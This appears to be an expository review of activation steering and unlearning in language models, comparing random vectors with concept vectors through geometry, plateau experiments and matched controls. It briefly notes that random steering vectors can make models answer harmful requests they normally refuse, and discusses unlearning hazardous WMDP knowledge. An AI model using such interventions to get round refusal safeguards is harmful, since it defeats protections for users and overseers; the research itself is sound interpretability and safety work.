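# Random versus Meaningful Targets in Steering and Editing Model Activations

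## Background: activations, directions and what counts as random

A large language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Researchers can change what the model does by changing its activations, without changing the prompt. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. Other methods train the weights so that the model produces different activations on its own. Both approaches require researchers to choose a vector, which can represent a concept such as refusal, truthfulness or positive sentiment, or be generated at random.

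The standard explanation for why steering works is that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. If so, a random direction should do nothing useful, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will almost never lie close to the relevant one. Many experiments support this prediction. But some interventions work about as well with a random vector as with a meaningful one, and it is not obvious beforehand which ones will.

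In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that a random vector sometimes worked as well as a meaningful one and sometimes much worse, even in the same model. They tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The unmodified model scored 54.4% on WMDP, a four-choice test of such knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. When they trained the model's internal states on dangerous text toward a random vector, the score fell to 25.6%. A vector representing truthfulness did slightly worse, at 28.2%. They then trained the model to delete whatever its internal states contained along the chosen vector instead. This lowered the score to 32.9% with the truthfulness vector, but only to 50.2% with the random one. In their sentiment experiments, however, deleting along a random vector lowered the score to 37.7%,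 close to the 35.4% for a sentiment vector.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered the model Qwen2.5-7B along random directions on eleven tasks. The average success rate was 32.0% with a fixed steering strength. It rose to 72.4% when a small trained component recomputed the strength at every token, compared with 86.5% for directions that represented the tasks.

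### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The vector contains d numbers, where d is fixed for each model (4,096 in Mistral-7B).

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer does not compute this vector afresh at each layer. Each component of a layer reads the current vector and adds its own output to it. In the notation of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024),

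x_post = x_pre + W_out t,

where t is the component's internal result and W_out is the matrix that writes it out. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map converts it into a score for every possible next token.

This structure makes it natural to try adding a vector. If an experimenter adds one at layer 15, it stays in the sum, and layer 16 receives it as part of its input, just as it receives the outputs of earlier layers. Later layers may amplify it, cancel it or make no use of it.

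### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that some of these vectors mean something goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with a picture of a mountain: the activation extends a long way along directions for "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak", and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn" too. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a formal version, in which an activation is a sum of one vector for each concept present:

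h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

If activations have this form, adding more of c₁ should strengthen concept 1, and subtracting c₁ should remove it.

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which Mistral 7B and GPT-2 small arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a feature that fails the test is not one of those represented as directions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for one named feature, in one model,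 at one layer, on one dataset.

Papers often conflate two claims about a feature. The first is that the feature is linearly decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can predict it from the activations. The second is that the model uses that representation to produce its output. A classifier's accuracy supports only the first claim, whereas steering and ablation test the second. The distinction matters for random directions because later layers take whatever is in the residual stream as input, so a direction can change the output without encoding any concept.

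### Making a concept vector

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, set out the usual recipes side by side. The simplest is the difference of means. The researcher collects activations from texts that show the concept (h⁺) and from texts that do not (h⁻), averages each set, and subtracts:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a widely used estimator. A common form, contrastive activation addition, averages the activation differences within matched pairs of prompts.

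Another method trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts from h·w whether the concept is present, and uses the learned weights w as the concept vector. Dang and colleagues do this with logistic regression and scale the weights to length 1.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions first and name them afterwards. An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a column of the SAE's decoder matrix. A person or, more often, another language model then names the direction based on the texts on which it is active. Steering with an SAE means adding the decoder column whose name matches the desired concept.

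None of these methods guarantees that the vector represents the concept it is named after. A difference of means captures every difference between the two sets of texts. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which the letters A, B and C always stood for taboo, normal and expected. Then they reassigned the letters and steered again. Under one reassignment, steering favoured the letters originally paired with the target by 3.00 units of log likelihood and moved the intended meaning by −0.33, so the vector encoded the letter at least as much as the norm.

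A concept vector is also an estimate from finite data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.82 between difference-of-means vectors fitted to two separate halves of a small set of items. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.) Vectors from a regularised regression on the same items separated the test examples about as well, but the cosine similarity between the vectors from the two halves was only 0.29. The direction found for a concept can therefore depend a good deal on the fitting method, even when every version classifies well.

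### Addition and ablation

Take v to be a vector of length 1. Addition replaces each activation h by

h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. Every activation moves the same distance in the same direction, whatever it held before. A strength of 10 can be enormous in one model and negligible in another, so it is best to state α relative to the norm (the length) of h.

Ablation replaces h by

h − (h·v)v.

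The number h·v measures how far h extends along v. Ablation subtracts (h·v)v from h, which leaves h with no component along v. This form of ablation has no strength to tune. The size of the change is |h·v|, so it depends only on how far h already extended along v.

An experimenter can make ablation permanent by editing the weights. Replacing a component's output matrix W_out with W_out − vvᵀW_out removes the v-part from that component's output. If no earlier component has written anything along v, the stream stays clear of v. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* uses this argument to show that editing the weights is equivalent to ablating at every step. Training methods also use the formulas for adding and ablating a direction, as targets. Dang and colleagues adjust the weights until the model's own activations on the chosen text approach h + cv, or h − c(h·v)v,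 for some coefficient c.

### Five things that papers call random

The word "random" covers procedures that differ a great deal, and results for one of them need not carry over to another.

- A uniform draw from the unit sphere. The usual method draws d independent numbers from a normal distribution and divides by the length of the result. Every direction is equally likely, hence the name "isotropic". Hsu and colleagues also filled vectors with +1 and −1 at random, which in high dimensions behaves almost identically.

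- A Gaussian matched to the activations' covariance. Real activations vary far more along some directions than along others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, generated artificial activations with the mean and covariance of real ones and took the difference between two of them. The result has no label, but it lies where the model's activations actually vary, and it changed GPT-2's predictions more than an isotropic direction of the same length.

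- A vector with entries drawn uniformly from [0, 1). As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, this is the target in RMU, the original method of unlearning by training activations toward a random vector. All the entries are positive, so these vectors crowd into one corner of the space. Two independent draws have a cosine of about 0.75, and each lies about 30 degrees from the vector whose entries are all equal.

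- Noise redrawn at every step. Here no direction persists, and the pushes tend to cancel over time. Dang and colleagues compared the two cases in training: a fixed random target lowered the WMDP score from 54.4% to 26.5%, while a target that they redrew at every step left it at 53.1%.

- A direction computed from shuffled labels. The researcher runs the ordinary recipe for a concept vector after scrambling which examples count as positive, so the result still carries a lot of the structure of the data.

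*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared three kinds of random direction with one steering vector in the model Qwen3-14B, meant to make the model agree less often with mistaken users. It computed the vector's cosine with 320 directions of each kind. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014 for isotropic directions, 0.338 for random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations varied most, and 0.577 for directions computed from shuffled labels. A shuffled-label control can point in almost the same direction as the steering vector.

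### How close a random direction comes to a concept

For the isotropic case there is a clean mathematical answer. Let w be a concept vector of length 1, and let u be a uniform draw from the unit sphere in d dimensions. Dang and colleagues prove that for any ε large enough for the bound to say anything,

|u·w| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−(d−1)ε²/2).

The bound follows from applying Lévy's lemma to the function f(u) = u·w. By this lemma, a function that changes slowly over a high-dimensional sphere is close to its average on nearly all of the sphere. The function f changes slowly because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving u changes f by no more than the distance moved. Its average is zero because u and −u are equally likely.

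The squares of u's components add up to 1 and all directions are equally likely, so the average of (u·w)² is 1/d. For d = 4,096, the typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. For ε = 0.05, the exponent is 4095 × 0.0025 / 2 ≈ 5.12 and 2exp(−5.12) ≈ 0.012, so the cosine stays within 0.05 of zero with probability at least 98.8%. This bound is somewhat loose, since a normal approximation puts the probability near 99.9%. It gives no information when ε is below about 0.018. Luo and colleagues measured a spread of 0.014, which matches 1/√d for Qwen3-14B, whose activations have 5,120 entries.

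A random vector that is nearly orthogonal to a concept direction can still affect the model's behaviour. A cosine of 0.016 is small, but it gives a random vector of length 64 a component of about 1 along any given concept direction, and the vector has components along all the others too. If a model had 10,000 unrelated concept directions, the largest cosine would typically be around 0.06. A random push therefore moves the activation slightly along nearly every concept direction at once, and the bound doesn't determine how the later layers will respond. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, which tested one behaviour at one layer of one model, the isotropic directions had on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect, although their average cosine with it was practically zero.

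Near-orthogonality is also weak evidence that two vectors are meaningful. Lee and colleagues recount that researchers once took right angles between the vectors of unrelated concepts as support for the linear representation hypothesis. This support became much weaker when others pointed out that the vectors of random concepts are also nearly orthogonal.

The same arithmetic applies to ablation. If w is the activation itself, scaled to length 1, then its component along a random direction has a length of about 1/64, so deleting that component once barely changes the activation. Adding a random vector, by contrast, can change the activation as much as the experimenter likes, given a large enough α.

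### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The first property to match in a control vector is its length, because a longer vector usually has a larger effect. Raw difference-of-means vectors do not have comparable lengths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes this to cancellation. The individual differences between positive and negative examples have similar norms across datasets, but their average is shorter when they point in different directions. Each control vector therefore needs the same norm as the specific vector it is compared with.

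Luo and colleagues argue that even this is not enough, because a model can be much more sensitive to one direction than to another of the same length. For a small push cv, the disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text is roughly

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv,

where κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and F is a matrix (the Fisher information) that records the model's local sensitivity. Matching lengths leaves vᵀFv free to vary. They instead chose c separately for each vector, so that κ always fell between 0.09 and 0.11. The two kinds of matching answer different questions. Equal norm shows which direction does more per unit of length, and equal κ shows which does more of the intended thing for the same amount of general disturbance. The second seems closer to what people usually want to know when they call a vector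 specific to a concept, though it costs more to compute and depends on the choice of neutral text.

The control must also act at the same layer and on the same tokens. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, with all vectors at equal norm, the push toward the old answer letters grew from 0.065 in probability halfway through the network to 0.215 three quarters of the way through. A random vector at one depth is therefore a poor control for a concept vector at another. When the real intervention varies from token to token, the control must vary with it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives the random direction the same magnitude as the real one at each position.

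A subtler mistake is to use a control that contains meaningful information. Lee and Heimersheim found this mistake in earlier work on GPT-2, where the "random" directions ran from the current activation toward an artificial one. Such a direction includes the negative of the current activation, so part of the effect came from erasing what the model had just computed. Using the difference between two artificial activations instead removed the problem and reduced the effect.

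A single random vector is a weak control, because it may happen to work unusually well or badly. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) provides a small-scale example of reasonable practice. It took 72 altered prompts on which a model had failed and moved the activations halfway back toward those of the unaltered prompt, which rescued 51.4% of the failures. Eight isotropic draws per case, at equal norm, rescued 2.78%, and eight draws at right angles to the real correction rescued 1.56%.

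Strict statistical tests need many more draws. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws per kind of control and found that, after correcting for three kinds, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. No vector could have passed their threshold of 0.01, so they increased the number of draws to 320 per kind.

### Disrupting, installing, removing

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if it treats different kinds of success as the same. For every result, it helps to ask whether the intervention disrupts a behaviour (the model stops doing something it could do before), installs one (the model starts doing a particular new thing), or removes one (by taking out the component the behaviour depends on).

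A random vector is most likely to succeed at disrupting a computation, such as by lowering a model's WMDP score to guessing level, because there are many ways to disrupt one. Installing a behaviour means producing one outcome among very many, which should favour a vector that carries information about that outcome. Removal by ablation works only if the vector coincides with something already present, and the arithmetic above makes that unlikely for a random vector. These are expectations, and Hsu and colleagues' result already casts doubt on the one about installing behaviours. Their random directions did so on several tasks once the steering strength could vary with the text.

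## How a network responds to a push in a random direction

A model's response to a random vector added to its activations depends on the later layers and, most of all, on the vector's length. Calculus implies that a short random vector barely changes any particular output. In language models, the vector can be surprisingly long before it has much effect. Beyond that range, it changes nearly everything, for a reason that has little to do with its direction.

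### The first-order prediction

Let f be one number that the model computes from the activation h, such as the score of "yes" as the next token. If an experimenter adds αv, where v has length 1 and α is small, then

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α(g·v),

where g is the gradient of f at h, the vector that records how fast f changes along each coordinate. The product g·v equals the norm of g times the cosine between g and v, so it is largest when v points along g. The typical cosine of 1/√d between a random direction and any fixed vector holds for g too, so a random direction typically has 1/√d of the effect of the best one, or 1/64 at d = 4,096. To change f as much as the best push does, a random push must be about 64 times as long, and half the time it moves f the wrong way.

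A concept vector is not the best direction either. If its cosine with the gradient g is 0.2, it has a fifth of the maximum effect, and a random vector has about a thirteenth of the concept vector's effect. This ratio varies from prompt to prompt because the gradient does.

The 1/√d rule applies to one chosen output. Many experiments instead measure the total disturbance to the model's predictions, usually as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is zero without a push and never negative, so it has no first-order term, only the quadratic one given earlier, ½α²vᵀFv. The average of vᵀFv over random directions is the mean of the d eigenvalues of F. Suppose a model with d = 4,096 were equally sensitive to 400 orthogonal directions and insensitive to the rest. A random push would then cause, on average, about a tenth (400/4,096) of the disturbance caused by the most disruptive push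 of the same length. A random direction can therefore disturb the predictions a fair amount while barely moving a chosen output.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues tested the first-order formula in GPT-2 in *Features that Make a Difference* (2024). They added isotropic random vectors of various sizes and recorded the change in the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The change correlated only weakly with the vector's length. The product of gradient and vector generally predicted it better, especially for small vectors and in later layers. The effect of a push varied by up to three orders of magnitude with its direction. The formula explains part of that spread, since some random vectors are nearly perpendicular to g and should barely change the loss.

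### The same square root in image classifiers

Adversarial perturbations are carefully chosen changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that flip the label an image classifier predicts. Random noise has to be far stronger to do the same. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) explained this difference with the geometry above. If the boundary where the label changes is flat and its nearest point is a distance r away, a step in a random direction must travel about r√d to reach it, because the step approaches the boundary only in proportion to its cosine with the perpendicular. For the ImageNet photographs used in the paper, √d is roughly 400.

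They also analysed an intermediate case, in which an attacker looks for the worst perturbation inside a random subspace of m dimensions. The required distance falls to about r√(d/m). When m is 1% of d, this distance is only ten times the minimum, so searching a small random subspace finds a much smaller perturbation than a single random draw does.

For classifiers with curved boundaries, the proof requires the curvature times r to be less than a small multiple of m/d. Fawzi and colleagues tested four combinations of network and dataset on 1,000 images each, and divided the measured distances by the predicted ones. The average ratios were between 1.00 and 1.10, even when m was a hundredth of d. The straight-line calculation was therefore still accurate in these classifiers at ten times the shortest distance to the boundary.

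### Flat regions around real activations

Language models respond nonlinearly to pushes on their activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, fed ten-token texts to GPT-2 small and rotated the last token's activation near the start of the network toward a covariance-matched random activation, keeping its norm fixed. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions. The divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by about 68% of its norm (2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68).

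KL divergence starts out quadratic, so any curve of this kind is flat at the very beginning. As a control for this, Heimersheim and Mendel started from an artificial activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, and the divergence rose almost at once. The wider flat region, which they call an activation plateau, surrounds the activations the model itself produces.

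In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process each token separately. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved the activation from that of one text to that of the other. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first text, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to that of the second. For other pairs, it changed at a fairly constant rate. The plateaus became flatter with each layer between the intervention and the measurement. They disappeared when the researchers froze the MLPs' output, but freezing attention, which moves information between tokens, made little difference.

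An MLP divides its input space into regions where it is linear or nearly so. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the stable regions around activations appear to be much larger than these, so staying within one linear region does not explain the flatness.

Generated text is similarly insensitive to random directions. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) trained steering vectors without specifying any behaviour. They fixed a vector's norm at an early layer and trained its direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For most of their examples, some intermediate norm gave fluent text that differed in substance from the usual answer. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, raised the accuracy of Qwen-1.8B on similar problems from 11% to 63%. Random vectors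 of the same norm typically either rephrased the usual answer or left it unchanged. Mack and Turner found no other norm at which random vectors did better.

They describe this comparison as a subjective impression and give no counts. Counts would matter because most of their learned vectors were unremarkable too. They trained 32 vectors on a request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses, and most only made the model rephrase its refusal. The observation supports a difference in how often random and learned vectors do something interesting, but it doesn't show how large that difference is.

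### The interference hypothesis

Heimersheim and Mendel use superposition to explain why a network would be flat around its own activations. In superposition, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles, and each active feature adds a small amount along many of the others. If every layer treated these small amounts as signal, errors would accumulate. A network that computes in superposition should therefore have some way to ignore small amounts along a feature direction while responding to large ones.

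They estimate that a real activation might contain about 100 active features out of some 20,000. A random push adds a little along thousands of the inactive ones, but each amount is too small to matter, which explains the plateau. This also implies that a push concentrated on a few real features should leave the plateau sooner than a random push of the same length.

Heimersheim and Mendel's test seemed to support this. Rotating an activation toward another real activation changed the predictions at a smaller angle than rotating it toward an artificial one. But these directions contained the negative of the original activation, the flaw Lee and Heimersheim identified. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison at layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens, with pushes of length 0 to 101, where two activations are on average 81.59 apart. When they used differences between two other activations,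 real and artificial pairs had nearly the same effect. SAE directions always had a larger effect than isotropic random ones, but whether they had a larger effect than covariance-matched ones depended on the type of SAE and on how many directions it used per activation. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result.

The question is not fully settled, because Olmo and colleagues found steeper gradients along differences between real activations than along covariance-matched random directions from layer 3 of GPT-2 onward. They measured the slope of the loss at the starting point, whereas Lee and Heimersheim averaged the KL divergence over pushes of finite length, so both results could be right. Neither study tests single features well, since the difference between two activations mixes hundreds of features.

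### Single features and their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a more direct test with contrastive directions, each the difference of means for one concept, such as gender, wealth or a programming language. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, again at constant norm, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. For each pair of directions, they defined the end of the plateau as the angle at which this movement reached half the smaller of the two maximum responses. They had first tried a single threshold for all directions, but some never reached it because sensitivities varied up to 70-fold when measured by KL divergence.

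High sensitivity alone would not show that a direction is a feature. The hypothesis makes a sharper claim, that the model responds to each feature separately, so a push split between two features should have to go further than a push along either one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim modelled the response as a function of

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ,

where v₁ and v₂ are the components of the push along the two directions and the weights w₁ and w₂ allow for different sensitivities. If p = 2, no direction is special, and mixtures do as well as the pure directions once each axis has been rescaled by its own sensitivity. If p is greater than 2, mixtures do worse. After rescaling, an even mixture must go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction, and the last column below applies this formula to the fitted averages.

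| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE decoder columns | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| Vectors from Mack and Turner's method | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

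The most demanding control is the "differences between random texts", which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built with the same averaging as the contrastive directions, but from texts with no concept in common. These differences behaved like isotropic noise. The contrastive result held in five other models, and the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0 as the researchers turned the contrastive directions toward random ones.

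The effect is consistent but small for two directions, and it could be larger for a push spread over many. If the same formula held for 1,000 orthogonal features, an even mixture would have to go 1,000^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far, or about 1.6 times for p = 2.3. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments mixed only two directions. The exponents may also be underestimates. In a toy network with known true features, p was 3 to 3.4 along those features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

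However, a direction with a high exponent is not necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximised p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Other explanations for the plateaus

Flat regions have possible explanations other than the interference hypothesis. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the MLPs' outputs change little with their inputs within plateaus and a lot at the boundaries between them. This description doesn't refer to features, and a network could develop such flatness simply because training rewards similar answers to similar inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim themselves suggest that plateaus may reflect this kind of learned robustness. They also suggest that real activations might lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and that later layers might correct small departures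 from it in any direction.

Evidence from artificial activations also fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis. If an activation is a sum of a few features, and SAEs find those features, then an activation built from SAE directions should have a plateau around it. Giglemiani and colleagues (2024) built such activations in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. Matching the statistics and geometry of real SAE directions made the artificial activations behave more like real ones, but the plateaus did not appear. Either SAE directions differ from the model's features in some way that matters, or a plateau requires more than the right features in realistic amounts.

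On balance, there is good evidence that the plateaus exist and that isotropic random directions have a weaker effect than directions that follow the data. The evidence that networks suppress noise feature by feature is newer and rests mainly on exponents a little above 2.

### Whether a random component survives

A push that does not change the output may still be present in the residual stream. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tests how long a random component remains readable.

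The experiment used sequences of letters generated by hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step. A good predictor has to track the probability of each hidden state. The researchers found where language models represent these probabilities and chose a change to them that did not affect the next-letter prediction. They made this change by pushing the activations at one layer, over the last 5,000 tokens, and used probes to check whether it was still readable at later layers. For comparison, they pushed the activations by the same amount in a random direction and measured their component along that direction.

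The meaningful change generally remained readable if the push came in the second half of the network, but later layers tended to restore the original value if the push came earlier. The random component disappeared after pushes at a wider range of layers, which fits the idea that networks correct noise more readily than signal. But it could become readable again in later layers, while the meaningful change did not return once it was undone.

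The networks undid both random and meaningful pushes, but with different timing, so they do not simply remove random changes and keep meaningful ones. The researchers knew the random direction exactly but had to estimate the meaningful one with a probe, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The pattern appeared in the Qwen and Llama models but not in the Gemma models.

### When the push is no longer small

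The first-order formula treats the original activation as fixed and describes what the push adds to it. This description becomes inaccurate for a long push because nearly every transformer normalises the activation, rescaling it to a standard size, before each component reads the residual stream. Components therefore respond to the activation's direction and hardly at all to its length, and anything added to the activation reduces the share of what was there before.

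The size of the reduction follows from Pythagoras. Let u be a vector of length 1 at right angles to h, and add c times the norm of h along it:

h′ = h + c‖h‖u, so ‖h′‖ = ‖h‖√(1 + c²).

If we add c‖h‖u to an activation h, where u is a unit vector orthogonal to h, and then rescale the sum to the norm of h, the component along h shrinks to 1/√(1 + c²) of its original size. The component along u is c/√(1 + c²) times the norm of h. These formulas hold almost exactly when u is an isotropic random direction, because such a direction is nearly orthogonal to h.

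- At c = 0.1, the original content keeps 99.5% of its size, and the push is harmless in this respect.
- At c = 0.75, the original content shrinks to 0.80 and the random component is 0.60.
- At c = 2, the original content shrinks to 0.45 and the random component is 0.89, about twice as large.

These values can be compared with the plateau experiments, because adding a vector and then normalising rotates the activation by the angle whose tangent is c. A push of c = 0.75 is a rotation of 37 degrees, just inside the flat region that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 small, while a push of c = 2 is a rotation of 63 degrees, well outside it. The comparison is only approximate for other models and layers.

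Attention amplifies the loss of the tokens' original content. It sets how much information one token takes from another by multiplying a vector computed from the first with a vector computed from the second. If both tokens receive the push, the original content shrinks in both vectors, so its contribution to the product falls to 1/(1 + c²) of its original size. This fraction is 0.64 at c = 0.75 and 0.20 at c = 2.

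Even at c = 2, the original information may still be present. If a concept's component was a tenth of the activation's norm, it is about 0.045 of the norm after the push and rescaling, while the random vector typically adds only about 0.014 along the same direction when d = 4,096. A probe could still find the concept. But the MLPs learned their thresholds on components of the usual size, and they also receive random input along thousands of other directions. A large random vector can therefore disrupt the model's computation without erasing the original information, which may be one reason RMU can lower test scores with an arbitrary target.

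This calculation doesn't depend on what u means. With c = 2, adding a truthfulness vector at right angles to h also shrinks the original content to 0.45.

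## Adding one fixed vector while the model runs

A concept vector obscures the original content at least as much as a random one does, so its usefulness must come from something else. The simplest test is to compare the two under matched conditions. For most behaviours tested this way, the concept vector has a clear effect and the random one has little. Refusal is the main exception, because random vectors sometimes make a model answer harmful requests that it normally turns down.

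### The first random controls

In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made steering vectors from single pairs of prompts. They ran GPT-2-XL on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to its activations while it processed a new prompt. The completions became more loving. They considered this stronger evidence for linear representations than a probe's accuracy, because it showed that the model used the direction.

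That argument needs a control, since adding an arbitrary vector might have changed the text too. In early experiments, the same researchers had drawn a random vector from a normal distribution and scaled it at each position to match the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. Adding it did not visibly change the kind of text GPT-2-XL wrote. At ten times that length, it changed the completions noticeably, but they stayed about as coherent as before.

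This tolerance is less impressive than it sounds because the vectors were added to only the first few tokens of the prompt. "Anger" minus "Calm" changed two positions, where it was roughly as long as the activations. At ten times that length, the original content at those two positions shrank to about a tenth, but the other tokens kept theirs. Most later studies add the vector to every token, which is much more disruptive.

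Over dozens of prompts, the random vector also changed GPT-2-XL's next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. It didn't make the text any angrier, which is decent evidence that the anger vector's effect was specific. In the GPT-2 small experiments described earlier, isotropic random directions changed the predictions less than SAE directions did, so random vectors don't consistently change predictions more or less than meaningful ones.

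Another of these early tests shows why "random" has to describe the vector and not the text used to compute it. The researchers subtracted the activations for spaces from those for a meaningless string of letters. With a very large coefficient, the resulting vector made GPT-2-XL produce keyboard-mashing nonsense. Gibberish is a kind of text that a model can write, so a vector computed from it is a concept vector.

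### Concept vectors against random ones

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a typical recent result from steering Gemma-2-9B-IT toward using analogies. Adding the analogy vector at a coefficient of 1 raised a score for the generated text to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22 at every coefficient from 0 to 2. Subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered a separate analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41.

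In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) counted a concept as passing their test only if random directions failed it. For Paris, they built a direction by subtracting a neutral baseline from the average activation on sentences about Paris, scaled it to a fixed fraction of the activation's norm, and added it to the activation. The Paris direction had to make words for Paris more likely relative to words for Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to have no such effect. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed.

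For those rates, the researchers had chosen the layers and strengths using other concepts. With one hand-picked setting for all five models (two thirds of the way through the network, with an added vector as long as the activation), the pass rate on a smaller set of concepts ranged from 25% to 88%. The effect of a concept vector grew with steering strength, peaked at low to intermediate strengths, and then fell as the steering began to damage the output.

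Comparing the two vectors at a single matched strength can therefore mislead. If the strength is too low, neither vector does much. Well past the peak, both mostly do damage, and the concept vector may look little better than noise. It is safer to compare them over a range of strengths, each stated relative to the activation's norm. In the Qwen3 models, a coefficient of 1 on the raw difference of means displaced the activation by 12% to 27% of its norm, with no clear relation to model size.

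Two vectors of equal length can also rotate the same activation by different amounts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, worked out the steering strength that brings an activation h to a chosen cosine γ with a concept direction:

α = ‖h‖ (γ√(1 − a²)/√(1 − γ²) − a),

where a is the cosine before steering. For a random direction, a is close to zero on every token, so a cosine of 0.6 always takes a push of about 0.75 times the norm. If a token already has a cosine of 0.2 with a concept direction, the same target takes a push of only about 0.53 times the norm. A fixed strength therefore moves all tokens to nearly the same angle with a random vector when their norms are equal, but to varying angles with a concept vector.

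The type of random direction also affects how much damage a control does. Aparin and Gaintseva held an activation's norm and its cosine with the concept fixed, and rotated the rest of the activation toward another direction. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Random directions raised perplexity least, the directions of greatest variance raised it most, and concept directions from other datasets fell in between. An isotropic random vector therefore sets a low baseline for side effects. If a concept vector damages fluency more than an isotropic one, the reason may be only that it lies along directions in which real activations vary.

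### Why one random draw is a weak control

Random vectors often have an average effect near zero, but individual ones can have larger effects. *GEMS* (2026) tested vectors for standpoints such as utilitarianism by counting how often each one raised the probability of a matching group of words across 50 cases. The concept vectors did so in about 77% of cases on average. Random vectors from three seeds, tested under 18 conditions, averaged about 48%, which is close to chance, but their rate in individual conditions ranged from 10% to 76%.

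Chance variation between cases cannot explain that range. If each case were an independent coin toss, the rate over 50 cases would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so 10% lies more than five standard deviations below one half. A better explanation may come from the first-order formula, in which a push along v changes an output by about α(g·v). The gradient g for a given group of words probably points in roughly similar directions on many prompts, so a random vector with a positive g·v on one prompt tends to have a positive g·v on the others. The direction of its effect is arbitrary but tends to be the same across prompts. An experimenter who drew only the vector with the 76% rate would conclude that the concept vectors had no special effect.

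In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts by having language models write stories and using another model to pick out the main events. An event counted as social if it changed the relations between characters, for instance through an alliance or a conflict. They then trained a probe to predict, from the activation at the end of one event, whether the next event would be social.

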